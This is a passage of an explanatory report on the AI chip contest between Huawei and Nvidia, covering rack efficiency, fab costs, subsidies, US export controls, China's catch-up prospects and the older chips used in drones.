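| 8-bit operations per second (quadrillions) | 58.8 | 1,260 |
| 16-bit operations per second (quadrillions) | 31.1 | 288 |
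| Memory (terabytes) | 6.1 | 20.7 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 256 | 1,400 |
| Power | about 100 kW | about 180 kW |
| 8-bit operations per second per watt (trillions) | 0.59 | 7.0 |
| 16-bit operations per second per watt (trillions) | 0.31 | 1.6 |

Nvidia does not give the power of a rack. The 180 kilowatts come from its statement that a 100-megawatt site can run 40,000 of these GPUs, or 2.5 kilowatts for each. That includes a share of the site's other equipment, while Huawei's figure covers only the cabinet, so the comparison is somewhat generous to Huawei. (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* puts the GPU alone at roughly 1.8 kilowatts.)

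Nvidia's system therefore does about 12 times as many 8-bit operations per watt and 5 times as many 16-bit ones. The 16-bit gap has roughly doubled since the 2025 pair. Nvidia's own progress accounts for much of this. Its previous rack, the GB300, does about 2.4 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt (based on SemiAnalysis figures), only four times as many as the Atlas 950.

Huawei can also no longer win on total speed by using a larger system, at least at the sizes it has shown. The largest Atlas 950 on its product page has 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets. It runs 8-bit operations at about three-quarters the speed of a single Vera Rubin rack and draws about nine times as much power. Huawei announced an 8,192-chip version in September 2025, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* reports that the company had publicly shown only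 the 1,024-chip version.

#### Whether electricity is a good trade

To match one Vera Rubin rack in 8-bit operations, Huawei would need about 1,370 chips drawing 2.1 megawatts. The extra electricity would cost around $1.4 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $7 million over five years. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, the version in this system, so the chips would cost $27 million, far more than the extra electricity despite their poor efficiency.

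China also has enough electricity to run Huawei's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. If all of them drew as much power as those in the Atlas 950, they would need about 2.3 gigawatts, less than a tenth of one per cent of China's generating capacity. Huawei can use more electricity to make up for weaker chips as long as it has enough of them, but it told customers in September that its production still fell short of domestic demand.

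Systems with more chips also fail more often. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a system of 1,370 chips has a failure about every 32 hours, while a system of 72 has one about every 25 days. Communication between chips also gets harder as systems grow. In an Nvidia rack, all 72 GPUs can exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei achieved this with 384 chips, but its 8,192-chip design connects them in layers of 64, 1,024 and 8,192, and data travelling between distant chips has to use shared links that may be congested.

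Mixture-of-experts models suit this arrangement. They consist of many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Spreading the experts over more chips gives the model more memory and each chip less work. Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei competes best, but notes that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge them. Huawei says customers have deployed more than 1,000 systems of the older design, which is built from the 910C (TechNode, *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026).

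### What the leaders pay

Companies with access to the best machines also spend heavily on factories and equipment. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on how governments might hold back chip progress, lists the prices of new chip factories. A leading one cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, and in 2017 TSMC estimated that its next would cost $20 billion. Without adjusting for inflation, these figures imply that the price doubled about every five years. A lithography machine cost $40 million in 2009, while a standard EUV machine now costs around $200 million and a High-NA machine $400 million.

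The essay also quotes an argument that the price of a factory matters less than what it produces. Suppose a $20 billion factory makes 50,000 wafers a month and its owner spreads the cost over five years. Each wafer then has to recover about $6,700, or $13,300 if the factory runs at half capacity. A company with many customers can therefore charge less than a newcomer with identical machines, and it learns faster how to avoid defects. This helps explain why 20 companies made chips at 130 nm, five at 22 nm, and only three (TSMC, Samsung and Intel) now compete to make the most advanced chips.

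Governments pay part of the bill. The table lists the main programmes the governments have announced.

| Place | Support | Form |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $39 billion for factories under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 | Mostly grants, plus a tax credit raised from 25 to 35 per cent in 2025 |
| European Union | €43 billion by 2030 | Public and private investment together |
| Japan | At least ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) by 2030, for chips and AI | Grants, investments and guarantees |
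| Taiwan | 25 per cent of qualifying research spending | Tax credit, with another 5 per cent for new machinery |
| South Korea | 33 trillion won (about $23 billion), announced in 2025 | Loans, infrastructure and other support |
| China | 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) in its third national chip fund, from 2024 | Investments in companies |

These sums are not directly comparable. A loan costs a government much less than a grant of the same size, the European total includes private money, and the figure for China's fund excludes local subsidies and cheap land. A 35 per cent credit on the full cost of the $20 billion factory would lower the cost per wafer from $6,700 to $4,300. That saving is smaller than the loss from running the factory half empty, so even a subsidised factory needs enough customers. The European Union wants 20 per cent of the world chip market by 2030, but its Court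 of Auditors warned in 2025 that the share might reach only 11.7 per cent.

### Export controls and their price

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of tools for making advanced chips. It tightened the limits on chips a year later and restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened one of the limits by agreeing to consider licences case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200.

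That decision could matter more than anything SMIC does this year. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei produces in 2026 will be able to do as many operations as 880,000 Nvidia H100s. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so a million H200s would give China more computing power than Huawei's entire output. But licences do not guarantee sales. In 2025 Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

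Sellers bear some of the cost. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in the spring of 2025 after the United States restricted exports of its H20 chip. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, so new restrictions on older machines threaten a large part of its income. Controls can also move business to other sellers. They do not cover the machines that Besi, a Dutch company, makes for joining chips face to face. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter.

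China can retaliate, too. In 2025 the United States blocked a wide range of chip design software. Ahmad and Wagner report that it lifted the restrictions within two months as part of a deal over rare earths, metals whose supply China dominates. Huawei remained cut off from the software and developed its own with SMIC and Chinese universities.

Smuggling and stockpiles have also weakened the controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers in 2024 through an intermediary. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei also stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the ban, enough for 1.6 million of its 910C chips. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

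### Whether a slower frontier lets followers catch up

A follower that stays a fixed number of years behind gets closer to the leader when progress slows. If the leader's chips improve by a fraction g each year, then

leader's advantage = (1 + g)^(years behind)

If chips improve by 40 per cent a year, a follower four years behind has chips 3.8 times worse than the leader's. If they improve by 10 per cent a year, the follower's chips are only 1.5 times worse, and it can make up the difference by buying 50 per cent more of them. With slower improvement, old chips would also stay useful for longer, so the follower's stock would keep its value.

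This reasoning works fairly well for transistors. Because density takes seven to eight years to double, SMIC can stay near half of TSMC's density without matching its machines. But progress in AI chips has not slowed in the same way. Huawei's best chip in 2026 does half as many 8-bit operations as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in 4-bit operations per chip to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times within a year, as Nvidia moves to Rubin.

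Those who expect the lead to last can also point to production. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 5.9 million Nvidia chips, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of that computing power. Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's production. Of its 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 use a slower kind, good enough for processing prompts but less suited to generating answers. The rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory.

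Epoch AI also models what Huawei could make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, and splits the gap into two factors.

| | Nvidia's advantage in usable memory | Advantage in computing per gigabyte | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | about 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | about 100 times |

These figures allow a rough test of the catch-up claim. If chip designs stopped improving on both sides, Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte would stay at 2.7 times. If China's memory makers still expanded as planned, the overall gap in 2028 would be about 30 times (11 × 2.7) instead of 100. That would help Huawei a good deal, but Nvidia would still be far ahead because it would have so much more memory.

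A longer stall would help Huawei more. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic case, where Chinese factories start 2 million memory wafers a month and devote 30 per cent of them to high-bandwidth memory. That would be only 12 to 18 per cent of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. Huawei could catch up some years later if Nvidia's output stayed at that level, but a halt in chip design would not stop Nvidia from making more chips, and its memory suppliers are building new factories too.

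The gap is smaller by other measures. The 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B300 and, on Epoch AI's assumed prices, costs half as much, so the two offer equal bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth per dollar matters most for running models. For training, software is another obstacle. Huawei's engineers tried to help DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

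Ferguson is more impressed by China's progress. He writes that American export controls have long failed and that China's AI industry now sustains itself and is approaching parity with America's. But he gives no figures for chips, and Chinese developers still use Nvidia's, so their good models are weak evidence of good Chinese chips. Ahmad and Wagner see China advancing without closing the gap, and note that domestic chips could matter strategically once they are good enough for phones, networks and sensitive government work. They also report that SMIC is licensing its processes to another Chinese foundry at the government's direction, which makes controls aimed at SMIC alone less effective.

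The next few years should give clearer evidence. The year 2027 will be the first in which Huawei has little stockpiled memory to draw on. If its chip output keeps rising then, either Chinese memory production or smuggling has grown faster than Epoch AI expects. The catch-up claim would also gain support if Chinese companies trained leading models entirely on Ascend chips, or if Nvidia's advantage per chip shrank for two generations in a row. Huawei has already brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, by nine months to early 2027. But the chip will perform only 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, which matches Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

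Evidence for a lasting lead would include a fall in Huawei's output once the stockpile is gone, poor yields on larger packages, or a delay to LogicFolding, its plan for stacking layers of logic. Huawei reports that a 2026 phone chip made this way has 54 per cent more transistors for its area and uses 41 per cent less power. An AI chip is much harder to stack. At the defect density in the earlier example, about half of two-layer stacks of phone-sized dies would work, but only 1 or 2 per cent of stacks of 800 mm² dies would. Huawei does not plan a stacked Ascend until 2030, while Nvidia expects to stack denser layers in 2028.

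### The older chips in drones

Most of this contest has little to do with cheap drones. The flight controller, which keeps a drone level, usually runs on a microcontroller, a small processor with its own memory. Common microcontrollers are made on 40 to 90 nm processes, which many companies operate, including several in China. These chips cost a few dollars and also go into washing machines, cars and toys.

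American controls on AI chips do not cover the low-powered chips in small robot computers and cheap guidance units. The 2023 rule scores a chip by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The main limit is 4,800, with a lower one of 1,600 for chips that pack a lot of computing into a small area. An H100 scores about 15,800. The smallest Jetson computer that Nvidia sells for robots scores at most 536 (67 × 8), and the chips in $50 guidance units probably score far less.

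The number of chips is also small by the industry's standards. Suppose each of the ten million drones that Ukraine expects to build in 2026 needs one 50 mm² processor. A standard wafer holds about 1,300 such processors, and if 80 per cent work, the drones would need fewer than 10,000 wafers. One factory making 50,000 wafers a month could make that many in about six days.

Governments have also tried to restrict older chips. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan keep a common list of goods that Russia needs for its weapons, with ordinary processors and memory chips in the top tier. Russia still obtains them through traders in other countries. A supplier cannot track hundreds of millions of microcontrollers that distributors sell by the reel the way it can track a few thousand data-centre systems.

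Some drones do carry better chips. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence reported finding an Nvidia Jetson Orin in a Russian attack drone that searches for targets by itself. Samsung makes the Orin's processor with an 8 nm process, so even this chip is several generations behind the most advanced ones. The transistor density of SMIC's chips suggests that China could make something comparable. Controls on data-centre chips might slow the training of a large model for such drones, but a developer can train a recognition network with 10 million parameters on an ordinary gaming card.
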